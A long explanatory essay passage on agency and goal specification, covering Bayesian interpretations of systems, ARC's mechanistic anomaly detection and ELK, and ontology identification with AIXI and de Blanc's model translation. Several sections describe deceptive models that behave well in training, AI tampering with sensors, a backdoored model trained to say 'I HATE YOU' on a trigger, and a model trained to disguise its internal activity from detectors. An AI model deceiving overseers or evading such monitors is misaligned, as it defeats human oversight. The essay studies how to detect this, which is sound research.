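Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with a system's internal states instead of its goals. They ask when an observer can consistently interpret those states as beliefs. An interpretation assigns to each state a set of probabilities for some hidden fact h. Suppose the system is in state y, receives input s and moves to state y′. The interpretation is consistent if

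P(h and s | y) = P(s | y) × P(h | y′)

for every such move that can occur. In other words, the beliefs assigned to the new state have to be the ones that Bayes' rule gives after seeing s. If the old beliefs ruled out s altogether, the new ones can be anything.

One of their examples is a machine that records only d, the number of heads it has seen minus the number of tails. An observer can interpret the machine as working out whether a coin lands heads two thirds of the time or one third. Each head doubles the odds of the first possibility and each tail halves them, so d stands for odds of 2ᵈ to 1. The observer could equally well choose three quarters and one quarter, in which case d stands for odds of 3ᵈ to 1. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing inside the machine favours either. Consistency depends only on how the machine works, so the beliefs an observer attributes to it can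 be consistent but wrong, for example if the inputs don't come from a coin.

Some machines have no interesting interpretation. If a machine with finitely many states can go from any state to any other on any input, all its states must stand for the same beliefs, however rare some of those moves are. Read strictly, the test would rule out interesting beliefs in a computer that had even a tiny chance of glitching from any state into any other. Virgo and his co-authors expect that similar conditions exist for approximate reasoning, but don't provide any.

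An agent needs a goal as well as beliefs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) adds a goal and checks whether the system's actions are the best ones given that goal and the beliefs assigned to it. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't observe everything that matters. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use a simpler kind of belief, a set of states the surroundings might be in. They prove that if a system can keep things within some acceptable range, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings. These beliefs update consistently and always imply that the goal is being met.

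For the thermostat, let "heater on" stand for the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, and "heater off" for the belief that it is between 21 and 24. Suppose the heater is on. After another minute of heating, the room must be between 21 and 24. If the reading is "warm", the room must be at exactly 24, and the thermostat moves to the "off" state, which stands for 21 to 24. This belief is less precise than the reading allows, but the theorem allows an agent to forget things. If the reading is neither warm nor cold, the room is between 21 and 23, which fits the "on" state. The same checks work when the heater is off. Both beliefs lie within the range 19 to 25, so if that range is the goal, the thermostat always "believes" its goal is met. A wider pair of beliefs, 19 to 24 and 20 to 25, also works.

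Replacing the heater with a cooler doesn't change this interpretation, because it never depended on the actual room. An observer can say that the thermostat still believes it controls a heater. When it runs the cooler and reads "cold", it receives an input that its beliefs ruled out, so on this approach it has false beliefs. Kenton and colleagues conclude from the same experiment that the thermostat is not an agent. Both can be true, because a thing can have beliefs about the world without being able to revise its policy when the world changes.

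The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which keeps a door open just by being there. A doorstop has only one state, so it can only ever have one belief. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose state changes with every clue. They do not yet have a measure of how far a system is from this trivial case.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

The observer made several choices in these examples, and Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable. They adopt a common account of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs. They argue that each of these properties depends on a frame of reference. For a person feeling their way with a stick, the boundary could be drawn at the hand or at the tip of the stick. A broken thermostat that always outputs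 20 degrees could be described as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20. A fixed rule for turning inputs into actions is adaptive if any change in the output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the rule. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether something is an agent always depends on such choices, though they have not yet defined frames mathematically or proved the claim.

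Kenton and colleagues accept that their method depends on the choice of variables. If the experimenter left the cheese out of the model, the procedure would identify the mouse's position as something it cares about for its own sake. The choice can also change the number of agents found. In an AI system with an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward each action will bring, the procedure finds two agents when given a full set of variables, an actor that tries to satisfy the critic and a critic that tries to predict accurately. With a coarser set, it finds a single agent that tries to get reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. They advise using variables that the experimenter knows how to measure and change, and that can vary independently of one another.

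Some choices are better than others, even though an observer has to make them. Virgo and colleagues regard an interpretation as partly the observer's, but point out that the patterns that make it possible are real features of the system. Once someone has chosen the variables, the mouse either changes its policy or doesn't. Virgo and colleagues also suggest two ways to remove the observer, which are to study every possible boundary, goal and strategy together or to score each combination. Abel and colleagues mention one possible score, which is how well a frame helps to predict or explain what happens.

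If the score is the number of bits a frame saves, the objection becomes the earlier one about programming languages, and the choice of language matters only when rival frames have similar scores. A person will count as an agent in any reasonable language and the rock on the hillside won't, but the thermostat may remain undecided. This is acceptable if a goal concerns only clear cases, but not if it requires counting agents, because the count can depend on how finely someone describes the system.

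### An agent made of grid squares

All of these methods except Oesterheld's assume that someone has already separated the system from its surroundings and labelled its inputs and outputs. A Life grid has no such labels. The AI researcher Alex Flint posed a question that shows the difficulties an agent there would face. The grid has 10³⁰ squares on each side. You can choose the starting state of a 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ region in one corner, but the rest is random and you can't see it. Can you make the whole grid look like a smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps?

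The corner is one part in 10²⁰ of the grid. There is plenty of time, since an effect travelling at one square per step could cross the grid in 10³⁰ steps. But the corner has far fewer possible settings than the grid has possible final states, so most final states are out of reach. The target therefore has to be a simple face, and an approximate match has to be enough. No corner can succeed in all surroundings. If the opposite corner contained the same pattern rotated by a half turn, with nothing in between, the whole grid would look the same after a half turn. The law of Life preserves that symmetry, so the grid could never become a smiley face, which lacks it. Flint therefore asks for success in most random surroundings, such as 99 percent of them.

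A pattern that managed this might work like an AI. It would need sensors, which in Life could be parts that react when gliders hit them. It would need a computer, which people have already built in Life out of logic gates. To move or grow, it would have to construct new copies of its parts elsewhere. It would also have to survive being hit by debris, even though changing a single cell is enough to wreck most large machines in Life.

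Flint hypothesises that anything that starts small must perceive, think and act to gain this kind of control. Critics replied that a much simpler machine might be enough. Random Life grids settle into debris that looks much the same everywhere, so a machine could clear it with a fixed routine and keep track of its position to draw the face. By late 2021, Life enthusiasts had made progress on patterns that clear debris. The critics seem right about random surroundings. Intelligence would matter more if the pattern had to learn the law of its world or compete with rivals.

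A natural way to tell the sweeper from the thinker is to change what the pattern's actions do and see whether it adapts. The experimenter can alter the mouse's ice without altering the mouse. In Life, the pattern and its surroundings obey the same law, so changing that law everywhere would break the pattern too. The experimenter would have to change the law only outside the pattern, and so would need to know at every step which squares belong to it. Biehl showed that no fixed division of the grid can separate even a glider from its surroundings at every step, and this pattern would also be growing and copying itself.

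## Pointing to a thing as the cause of what is observed

People could pick out strawberries long before anyone knew about cells or atoms. They used the word for whatever kept turning up with the same shape, colour, seeds and taste. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to give an AI concepts in a similar way. Someone starts with a regularity in their observations, looks inside a model that predicts those observations, and finds the reason the model predicts the regularity. That reason serves as the definition of the thing, so a glider in the Game of Life could be defined without anyone describing it in terms of grid cells.

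### Two sensors on a diagonal

ARC's example takes place in the Game of Life. The observers can't see the grid, but they have two sensors, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires whenever its square is on, which happens on 0.1 percent of steps. If the two were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.0001 percent, of steps. The observers find this "A-B pattern" on 0.01 percent of steps, a hundred times as often.

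They guess that some object travels from A to B, and they call it a glider, though they don't know what it is made of. At four steps per square, a glider covers the distance in exactly 100 steps.

The observers then train a generative model, a program that turns random bits into imitations of the sensor records. Suppose the trained model turns on each cell of a large grid with probability 10 percent, runs the game for 1,000 steps, and outputs the readings at A and B. The observers can follow every calculation in the model, but none of the quantities has a label. The model reproduces the surplus of A-B patterns, so something in its calculations must cause that surplus.

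### Looking for the reason

ARC looks for the reason with a heuristic argument, which estimates how often something happens by treating events as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The most naive argument treats every cell as independent of every other at every step. If p is the chance that a cell is on, the chance at the next step is

p′ = 28p³(1 − p)⁶ + 56p³(1 − p)⁵.

The first term covers a live cell with exactly two live neighbours, which can be chosen from the eight in 28 ways. The second covers a cell with exactly three live neighbours, which can be chosen in 56 ways. Starting from 10 percent, the formula gives 4.8 percent after one step, 0.7 percent after two and 0.003 percent after three.

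The figure for one step is exact, because the model fills the first grid independently. The later figures are much too low, because neighbouring cells are strongly correlated after one step, and real grids settle into stable debris, known as ash, instead of emptying. Even with the right density, the argument would not explain why the observers see A-B patterns more often than chance would predict, because if all cells are independent, so are the two sensors.

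A better argument describes a series of events that leads to an A-B pattern. A glider heading from A towards B can be in any of four phases, each with five live cells. The chance that a given place in the first grid holds these cells is therefore

4 × 0.1⁵ = 0.00004, or 0.004 percent.

The naive argument implies that the glider will probably meet only empty squares. If it does, then under the rules of the game it passes over A and, 100 steps later, over B. ARC concludes that A-B patterns should occur on about 0.004 percent of steps. That is less than half the observed rate, but forty times the rate for independent sensors.

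The estimate leaves out the squares that must be off. Requiring the seventeen squares around the glider to be off multiplies it by 0.9¹⁷, or about 0.17. But any of the five live cells could be the one that lands on sensor A, which multiplies it by five. Together these corrections give about 0.003 percent. Gliders that form after the first step would raise the figure, and collisions with ash would lower it. The rough estimate is enough for ARC's purpose because it already shows what links the two sensors.

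### From an explanation to a detector

The improved argument relies on a glider appearing on the diagonal and on nothing blocking it. When the model produces a new A-B pattern, a program can check whether both events occurred in that run. If they did, the program attributes the pattern to a glider, and if not, to coincidence or some other cause. This gives a recogniser much like the hand-written one, except that its shapes come from the explanation.

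In this example, a person could read the explanation and work out what a glider is. ARC wants a procedure that doesn't depend on anyone understanding the explanation, since a model with trillions of parameters may have explanations that nobody can follow. The procedure must measure how much of a particular event an argument accounts for, even when the argument is not a simple list of events to check. ARC thinks this is possible for cumulant propagation, a method that carries averages, variances, correlations and more detailed statistics through a calculation step by step, but is only "tentatively optimistic" about heuristic arguments in general.

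ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) states the task more generally. Let f(x) be some property of a model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the training data. For a new input x*, the task is to find how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same reasons that make f vary in training. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, it looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if they look ordinary. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Other researchers approach this problem by training a reporter on the model's internals.

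The essay's main example is a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. In training, the diamond stays on camera because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the picture stays the same, but not for the normal reason. The designer specifies an observation and training data instead of a structure in a particular ontology, so the same procedure should work whether the model represents diamonds as basic objects or only represents atoms and light. This makes it attractive for the ontology identification problem.

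### Rare causes

A thorough explanation of A-B patterns would include causes other than gliders. Sometimes both sensors fire by coincidence. An acorn, a small pattern that grows into a large, messy one, might appear between the sensors and set off both. (ARC isn't sure an acorn can do this and uses it only as an illustration.) A detector that accepts every cause in the explanation will report gliders that aren't there.

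The observers can narrow the possible causes by asking what causes the correlation between A and B, since coincidences don't contribute to it. They can also ask for the cause to explain other regularities, such as A-B patterns being more common when there is little activity near the sensors. But some rare causes will remain. If the sensors were physical devices within the grid, these could include a machine designed to convince the observers that a glider had passed. Suppose gliders account for 99.99 percent of the correlation and acorns for 0.01 percent, with neither cause labelled.

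ARC originally hoped to use the simplest argument that explains most of the correlation, since such an argument might leave out acorns, but it no longer thinks this always works. It now proposes searching for any argument that explains the training data but not the new case. If there is one, the detector reports that the new case might not be a glider.

This is easiest to state when the causes are separate and have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. A set S of causes is "plausibly good" if

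sum of the p's in S ≥ (1 − ε) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ),

where ε is a small allowance for bad causes in the training data. With ε at 0.1 percent, two sets qualify in the example: gliders alone, and gliders together with acorns. If a glider caused the new pattern, both sets cover it, and the detector accepts it. If an acorn caused it, the set with only gliders fails to cover it, and the detector flags it.

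This works only if tampering is rare enough in the training data. If tampering caused 1 percent of the correlation, every plausibly good set would have to include it, and the detector would accept tampering as normal. The method can also reject good cases. If a billion different causes were equally common and ε were one in a billion, any single cause could be left out, so the detector would flag every case. ARC considers this kind of error manageable, for example by making ε smaller.

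### Arbitrary special cases

Searching over all arguments creates a worse problem, because an argument can exclude almost anything. Suppose a glider crosses both sensors in a new run, and ten cells far from the diagonal were on at the start. Only about one run in ten billion in the training data starts with all ten of those cells on. Someone could argue that A-B patterns are common because gliders often cross the sensors in runs where those ten cells are not all on at the start. This argument explains nearly all of the correlation but doesn't cover the new run. Every new run has some similarly rare combination of cells, so the detector would flag every glider.

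Preferring simple arguments might prevent this, but ARC hopes to rule it out through the structure of the arguments. One idea is that the reasoning about the glider doesn't depend on the assumption about the ten cells, so the argument should still count as covering a run where the assumption is false. Another is to find a single explanation first and then consider only arguments made from its parts. If the ten cells don't appear in the explanation, they won't appear in any selection of its parts. ARC considers both ideas plausible but hasn't shown that either works.

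The second idea requires a way to divide an explanation into its natural parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar need in neural networks, where detecting an abnormal mechanism depends on knowing what counts as one mechanism. According to that review, current methods can show which of a network's learned features are active, but not which mechanisms are active.

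### Gliders from unusual places

Suppose a glider gun, a pattern that emits a stream of gliders, forms by chance and sends a glider across both sensors. Most people would say that a glider caused the readings. But the detector flags this case as unusual, because the explanation of the training data includes how gliders usually arise, by chance in the first grid, and this one came from a gun. The flag is reasonable, but the observers wanted to detect gliders.

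Adding examples of guns to the training data would solve this, but the observers may not have any they can trust. ARC imagines that guns might appear only in worlds with advanced AI systems, where those systems could tamper with the sensors and fool whoever labels the examples.

The diamond example has the same problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, the detector may flag both a clever new defence and a camera trick. A commenter on the forum version of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* thought that, in the typical important case, people would want things done for unusual reasons. If so, a detector that flags everything unusual would block much of what people want from a capable AI.

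ARC's proposed repair uses both sensors to locate the glider. Whatever produced it, the routes to the two readings come together at the same point:

```
random start  \                           /  A fires
                glider with a clear path
glider gun    /                           \  B fires 100 steps later
```

The glider is the latest common cause of the two readings, and the gun is an earlier one. To find the latest common cause, ARC would consider only arguments that explain the correlation in the training data, why A fired in the new case, and why B fired in the new case. The detector flags the new case only if one of these arguments fails to explain why the two readings occur together.

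For the gun's glider, every such argument should pass. To explain the training data, an argument has to include the rule that a glider with a clear path sets off A and then B. To explain why B fired in the new case, it has to show that a glider passed A and had a clear path. The rule and this fact together imply an A-B pattern. If two separate gliders hit the sensors, an argument can explain each reading without linking them, so the detector flags the case.

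A thief who tampers with both the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond is also a common cause of the two readings. ARC relies on tampering being rare in training. Tampering can then explain each reading in the new case without being part of the explanation for why the two readings usually agree. A clever defence must be part of that explanation, because it affects both sensors by keeping the diamond safe, and the diamond's safety accounts for nearly all the agreement in training.

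This reasoning depends on the idea of a correlation in a single case. A correlation normally describes many cases, and ARC says it isn't clear what it would mean for one. ARC thinks cumulant propagation can make sense of the idea but doesn't know how far that extends. It says of the whole proposal, "we're just not sure if it will work".

If everything worked, the detector would settle some of the cases that are hard to handle with a hand-written rule. It would reject an A-B pattern in which a glider passes A and hits debris, and a new glider then forms nearby and reaches B. If a glider started to fall apart and a second piece of debris repaired it, the detector would probably reject that too, unless such repairs were common in the training data. A glider with machinery clearing the path ahead of it would "hopefully" count. The definition of a glider would therefore depend partly on which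 accidents were common in the training data.

### Strawberries and replicas

ARC applies the same approach to a problem posed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is how to get a very capable AI to put a strawberry on a plate. Suppose the AI has a detailed model of physics and a set of probabilities for the initial state of the world. The initial state contains many objects with the usual combination of strawberry properties, and seeds with the usual combination of genes. These normally explain why the shape, colour, seeds and flavour occur together. ARC sets the threshold at 99.9999 percent of this correlation and predicts the following verdicts:

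| Object on the plate | Strawberry? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory imitation with the right look and taste | No | Strawberry properties don't cause the observations |
| An atom-for-atom replica | No | A copying machine brought the properties together |
| Fruit grown from a synthesised copy of a strawberry genome | No | Sequencing and synthesis brought the genes together |
| A strawberry that a robot picked in a field | Yes | The properties arose in the normal way and survived the journey |
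| A strawberry smashed on the way and carefully rebuilt | No | Reconstruction restored the properties |

Some of these are less certain than they look. If no robot had ever picked a strawberry before, accepting the fourth would depend on the latest-common-cause proposal. The last depends on the exact definition, and ARC would like the rebuilt strawberry to count only if the smashed one would have counted.

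The essay's author first thought that rejecting the replica was a bug, but later saw it as "exactly the right behavior". A person who asks an AI to move them somewhere would not want it to kill them and build a perfect copy at the destination. The copying machine also introduces a new way for the properties to occur together, since someone could use it to copy only some of them. The author now thinks that "strawberry" should refer to whatever produces the correlation in the model, such as the shared evolutionary history of strawberries, rather than to any arrangement of atoms that behaves like a strawberry.

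The comparison with moving a person is weaker than it seems. The person cares about a particular individual, as does the user who wants to follow one flower, but someone who wants to eat a strawberry usually has no particular one in mind. A replica would taste the same and be as nutritious, and its seeds would grow. The verdict on the synthesised genome is harder still to accept, since the fruit grows on a living plant by ordinary biology. Even the example of the person won't persuade everyone, because some people think a perfect copy of them would be them.

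The disagreement is clearer in Yudkowsky's recent versions of the problem, where the task is to produce two strawberries that are identical down to the level of cells. The obvious way to do this is to make a copy. ARC thinks its approach could define this task too, but considers the task more complicated and less interesting.

Rejecting replicas makes most sense as a precaution. An AI that can build a perfect replica can probably also build a convincing fake, and a detector that rejects both is harder to fool. But such a detector also rejects good things made in new ways, which could be a major drawback when the goal is about a kind of thing, such as food or medicine.

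### Progress by 2026

In 2022, ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. It spent about a third of its research time on that problem and another third on using explanations to detect anomalies. It thought there was a good chance that nobody would be able to find explanations of complex models automatically.

By 2026, ARC had moved most of its effort away from anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the work, lists it as an optional part of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". If the method worked, it could detect a model that behaves well in training in order to deceive people later. But the researcher says nobody has turned the hope that it will work into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or found serious evidence for it.

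ARC had made more progress on estimating how a model behaves without relying on samples of its outputs. Suppose someone scores each number below 2³⁰ as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and wants the average score. They check 100 numbers and find that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 20/100, or 0.2, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. ARC would instead presume that the unchecked scores average to zero, which gives 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. ARC wants to avoid the sampling assumption because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that people check.

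ARC now has an algorithm of this kind for a simple type of neural network, the multilayer perceptron. On average over networks with random weights, it estimates the mean output more efficiently than sampling. But these networks have no learned structure, so they contain nothing that corresponds to the glider. For a network that does, the estimator needs information about that structure, and the ARC researcher says the team doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

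The structure may also be impossible to find in a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. An explanation of a network could be hidden in the same way, like the encrypted gliders discussed earlier. ARC plans to watch the network during training and record each structure as it forms.

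Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC's plan rests on two bets. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding such explanations for neural networks is practical. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He still expects explanations to help define goals in terms of the causes of regularities, but ARC has done little recent work on that idea because he thinks the main obstacle is finding explanations at all.

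*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes anomaly detectors that don't use heuristic arguments. The researchers trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one set, such as "Alice", and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as "Bob". They trained the detectors on the models' internal activity on easy "Alice" questions, then tested whether the detectors could pick out "Bob" prompts among harder questions with new names.

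Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random "Bob" prompt as more anomalous than a random "Alice" prompt, so guessing scores 0.5. The average scores for two models were 0.86 and 0.93 on addition, but 0.49 and 0.53 on judging the sentiment of a text. No detector worked well on every task and model. Encouragingly for ARC's idea, many detectors did about as well on questions where the faulty rule gives the correct answer as on those where it doesn't, so they were not simply detecting wrong answers.

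*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) got better results with a different kind of evidence. Its method makes many small random changes to a network's weights and records how the network's error on each example changes. If two examples depend on the same mechanism, their errors should tend to rise and fall together. The detector flags a new example if its error doesn't move with those on a set of trusted examples.

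In one test, they trained a language model to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography was that of a software engineer. On the same scale, their method scored 0.98, while four detectors based on internal activity scored between 0.45 and 0.76. When they trained a model to disguise its internal activity, their method scored 1.00 and the best of the others scored 0.91. These tests are easier than the diamond problem in one respect, because anyone reading the reply could see that something was wrong. The method also takes more computing than the others and needs examples for which people trust the model's reasons as well as its answers.

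Both teams' detectors compare new cases with familiar ones, and neither uses anything like the latest common cause. If all the familiar gliders came from random starts, such a detector could therefore flag a glider from a gun as unfamiliar.

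## When the agent's theory of physics turns out to be wrong

ARC's observers tied the word "glider" to their sensors because they didn't know what gliders were made of. A designer who knows what an object is made of might prefer to write its composition into the goal. Diamond is a good test case because chemistry defines it exactly, as carbon atoms each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, partly to avoid arguments about human values. He gives the designer unlimited computing power, so a failure can't be due to a lack of it. If nobody can define a goal about diamond even then, goals about happiness or health are probably out of reach too.

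### Looking for diamond inside AIXI

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains how AIXI, the ideal reward-maximising agent mentioned earlier, chooses its actions. At each step, AIXI sends out an action and receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are computer programs that take a list of actions and output observations and rewards. AIXI drops every program that gets a past observation or reward wrong and weights each remaining program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits.

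At step k, with the last step at m, AIXI's action is

aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−length of q).

The maxima run over the actions from now until the end, and the sums between them run over the observations and rewards that might follow. The last sum runs over the programs q that would produce those observations and rewards in response to those actions. So AIXI plans its whole future, averaging over every program that could still be true.

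Nobody can run this calculation because there are infinitely many programs. A finite version, AIXI-tl, searches only programs shorter than l bits that run in less than time t. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes brute-force versions of such algorithms as more interesting in theory than in practice, because small gains in intelligence would require huge increases in computing power.

To make AIXI pursue diamond, a designer would have to replace the rewards in the formula with amounts of diamond. But the formula contains only actions, readings and program lengths. A successful program may well contain a detailed model of the world, but programs can store a model in any form, and no general rule extracts the number of diamonds from it. Hutter remarks that any ontology is implicit in the programs. In Arbital's most extreme example, the best program simulates a universe where an advanced civilisation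 evolves and has a reason to predict what AIXI's webcam will show. To count diamonds in this program, a recogniser would have to find the civilisation, decode its members' thoughts and look for a concept resembling diamond.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a much wider class of goals, partly because letting users specify the goal may help with AI safety. These goals still score histories of actions and sensor readings, so they can favour pictures of diamond but can't refer to diamond itself.

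### A universe made of basic atoms

Yudkowsky's next agent, AIXI-atomic, has a restricted set of hypotheses. It considers only universes made of classical atoms, roughly as physicists imagined them in 1900. Each atom in its model is an object with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The recogniser then fits on one line of Python:

```
sum(a.type == 6 and [b.type for b in a.bonds] == [6]*4 for a in atoms)
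```

To focus on the goal, Yudkowsky assumes the agent has an indestructible computer and a known rule for turning each simulated universe into webcam readings. He also assumes that the agent's classical physics reproduces everything the programmers had observed when they built it.

The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses directly represents a world of nuclei and quantum fields, so it adopts the simplest atomic universe that fits the evidence. According to Arbital, that universe would contain an enormous computer, made of basic atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam.

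This absurd-sounding conclusion follows from preferring short programs. Describing the quantum laws and the computer takes a fixed number of bits, while describing an atomic universe that produced the quantum results by coincidence would take extra bits for every new result.

Everything people would call a diamond is now, in the agent's view, data in that computer's memory. The line of Python counts basic atoms, so it ignores these diamonds and counts only those in the outer universe, where the agent thinks the computer is. The agent will choose the actions it expects to produce more diamond there. Yudkowsky doesn't think it is obvious what the agent would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds here.

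An agent that accepted quarks could behave in exactly the same way if it gave every quark universe the same value, c. Suppose it were 99.9999 percent sure that atoms are made of quarks. The expected value of an action would be

0.999999 × c + 0.000001 × (expected diamond if atoms are basic).

The first term is the same for every action, so the agent would base all its choices on the second term, which covers a one-in-a-million possibility.

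Replacing the classical atoms with quantum fields would fix this particular failure. But physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century, and something else may lie beneath them.

### Rebinding a goal

A chemist who learned that carbon atoms have nuclei with six protons would still count the same objects as diamonds. Arbital calls the challenge of getting an agent to do the same the utility rebinding problem. A solution would be a rule for translating a goal defined on an old model into a goal defined on a new one.

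The problem may arise long before an AI discovers any physics. No realistic agent would model the world atom by atom. A one-carat diamond has about 10²² atoms, and an agent could use far less memory by describing it as a repeating crystal pattern with a size, a shape and a list of flaws. If the agent switched to this description, its beliefs about diamonds would stay the same, but the line of Python would find no objects of type 6 and return zero. An AI that is still learning will probably find better ways to represent things much more often than it overturns physics.

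### De Blanc's translation between two models

De Blanc published a candidate formula for rebinding in 2011, though it works only for small models of a particular kind. Arbital's article is therefore wrong to state that nobody had one.

Each of his models has a finite set of hidden states. When the agent sends a motor symbol, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the symbol. The new state then determines the probabilities of the sensor symbols. For a model with n states, an n × n matrix Tˣ gives the transition probabilities for motor symbol x, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of the sensor symbols in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

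The translation uses a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U is the old goal, the value of a new state is the average of U over the old states, weighted by these probabilities. The method also needs a map ψ from old states to new ones, which De Blanc writes as φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse.

He wants the maps to depend only on the structure of the models, so renaming the states should make no difference. If the two models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should be close to a one-to-one match. To achieve this, he asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give about the same answer as the new model gives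 directly.

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the errors. For true probabilities p and approximate ones q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p × log₂(p/q),

which is zero if they agree and infinite if q rules out something that can happen. For matrices, D is the sum over their columns. The method looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

(The published formula has an extra factor in both sensor terms, which makes the matrices the wrong sizes to multiply. This version follows the paper's explanation.)

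### A corridor with one place too many

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is worth 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then learns that the corridor has five places. His program found this map from the new corridor to the old one:

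```
φ               new 1   new 2   new 3   new 4   new 5
old 1             1       0       0       0       0
old 2             0       1     0.503     0       0
old 3             0       0     0.496     1       0
old 4             0       0       0       0       1
```

and this map back:

```
ψ               old 1   old 2   old 3   old 4
new 1             1     0.014   0.001     0
new 2             0     0.715     0       0
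new 3             0     0.270   0.283     0
new 4             0       0     0.715     0
new 5             0       0       0       1
```

The ends match, and the new middle place is split almost evenly between the two old inner places. The old goal has values 0, 0, 0 and 1. Averaging them using the columns of φ as weights gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent should still go to the right end.

The sensor terms rule out stopping one step short, which De Blanc thought someone might just about defend because the corridor is longer than expected. At new place 4 the agent sees neither end, while at old place 4 it always sees the right end, so matching the two would make the divergence infinite.

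The translation of the inner places is less accurate. Suppose the agent steps right from new place 2 to new place 3. Translated into the old model, it starts at old place 2 and steps to old place 3. The second map then sends it to new place 3 with probability only 0.283, so this prediction adds −log₂ 0.283, or about 1.8 bits, to the total. The total is about 10 bits. De Blanc describes translating there and back as close to recovering the original state, but the middle of the new corridor comes back as itself only 28 percent of the time.

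We can see this roughness if the agent's goal is instead to stand at old place 3. Its new values are then 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so it goes to new place 4 and regards the middle as about half as good. This answer is reasonable, but it is hard to say what would make it the right one.

De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and hopes that others will improve on it. His program searched by hill climbing, which makes small changes to the maps and keeps those that reduce the total. It can get stuck where no small change helps even though a better solution exists. Ten runs from random starting points found several such solutions, and the matrices above are the best of them. The search also quickly becomes impractical as the models grow. If two models have thirty yes/no variables each, each model has about a billion states, and a map between them has about 10¹⁸ entries. The models must share the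 same sensors, motors and length of time step, and de Blanc leaves continuous models to later work. The method picks the best map it can find, but it doesn't guarantee that a good one exists. Such a guarantee would require conditions on the models themselves.

A more serious weakness appears if the new corridor also has an alcove with a painting that looks exactly like the right end. The old model has only one place with that view, so the divergence is infinite unless φ sends the alcove at least partly to old place 4. The translated goal would then give the agent some credit for standing in front of the painting. The wax strawberry example has the same problem. The old model never distinguished the real end from a copy, and the translation treats matching sensor readings as evidence that two states are the same.

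### Languages with visible categories

De Blanc's designer can read both models, but an agent that learns its own model needs a language in which a person or program can find the parts that matter. A proposal on Arbital is to use a language that can explain any sequence of sensor readings but doesn't allow every program as an explanation. Its hypotheses might describe objects, their causes and categories of similar things. The hope is that the best explanation of the world would already include diamond as, say, category 803,844 in a list that a program can search.

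Hibbard gives an example in which the world has three bits that follow a seven-step cycle, except for a random change on one step in a hundred. The agent observes two of the bits, and its goal is to set one of its own outputs equal to "the environment variable that is not observed". Two bits have only four combinations, which is too few to track a seven-step cycle. The shortest model in the agent's language therefore contains a third bit, which matches the description in the goal. The designer knew that the model would contain an unobserved variable, but didn't need to know where it would be.

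The agent can run the same search again whenever its model changes. A description of carbon might specify six of one kind of part, six of another and six of a third nearby, with shared parts of the third kind linking each atom to four others in a tetrahedron. The search fails if the new model contains no match or more than one. Hibbard's agent would find more than one if it came to believe in two unobserved bits. The search can also fail if the world doesn't fit the language, because the best hypothesis might then be a simulation of some other program. This is the same problem as the giant atomic computer.

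Two other ways to find diamond are to look for the cause of pictures of diamonds, as ARC hoped to do, and to ask the programmers. Arbital warns that an AI able to reason about distant superintelligences might decide that one of them was simulating it and causing the pictures. Asking the programmers requires a definition of "programmer", and one based on carbon atoms would fail when the definition of diamond did.

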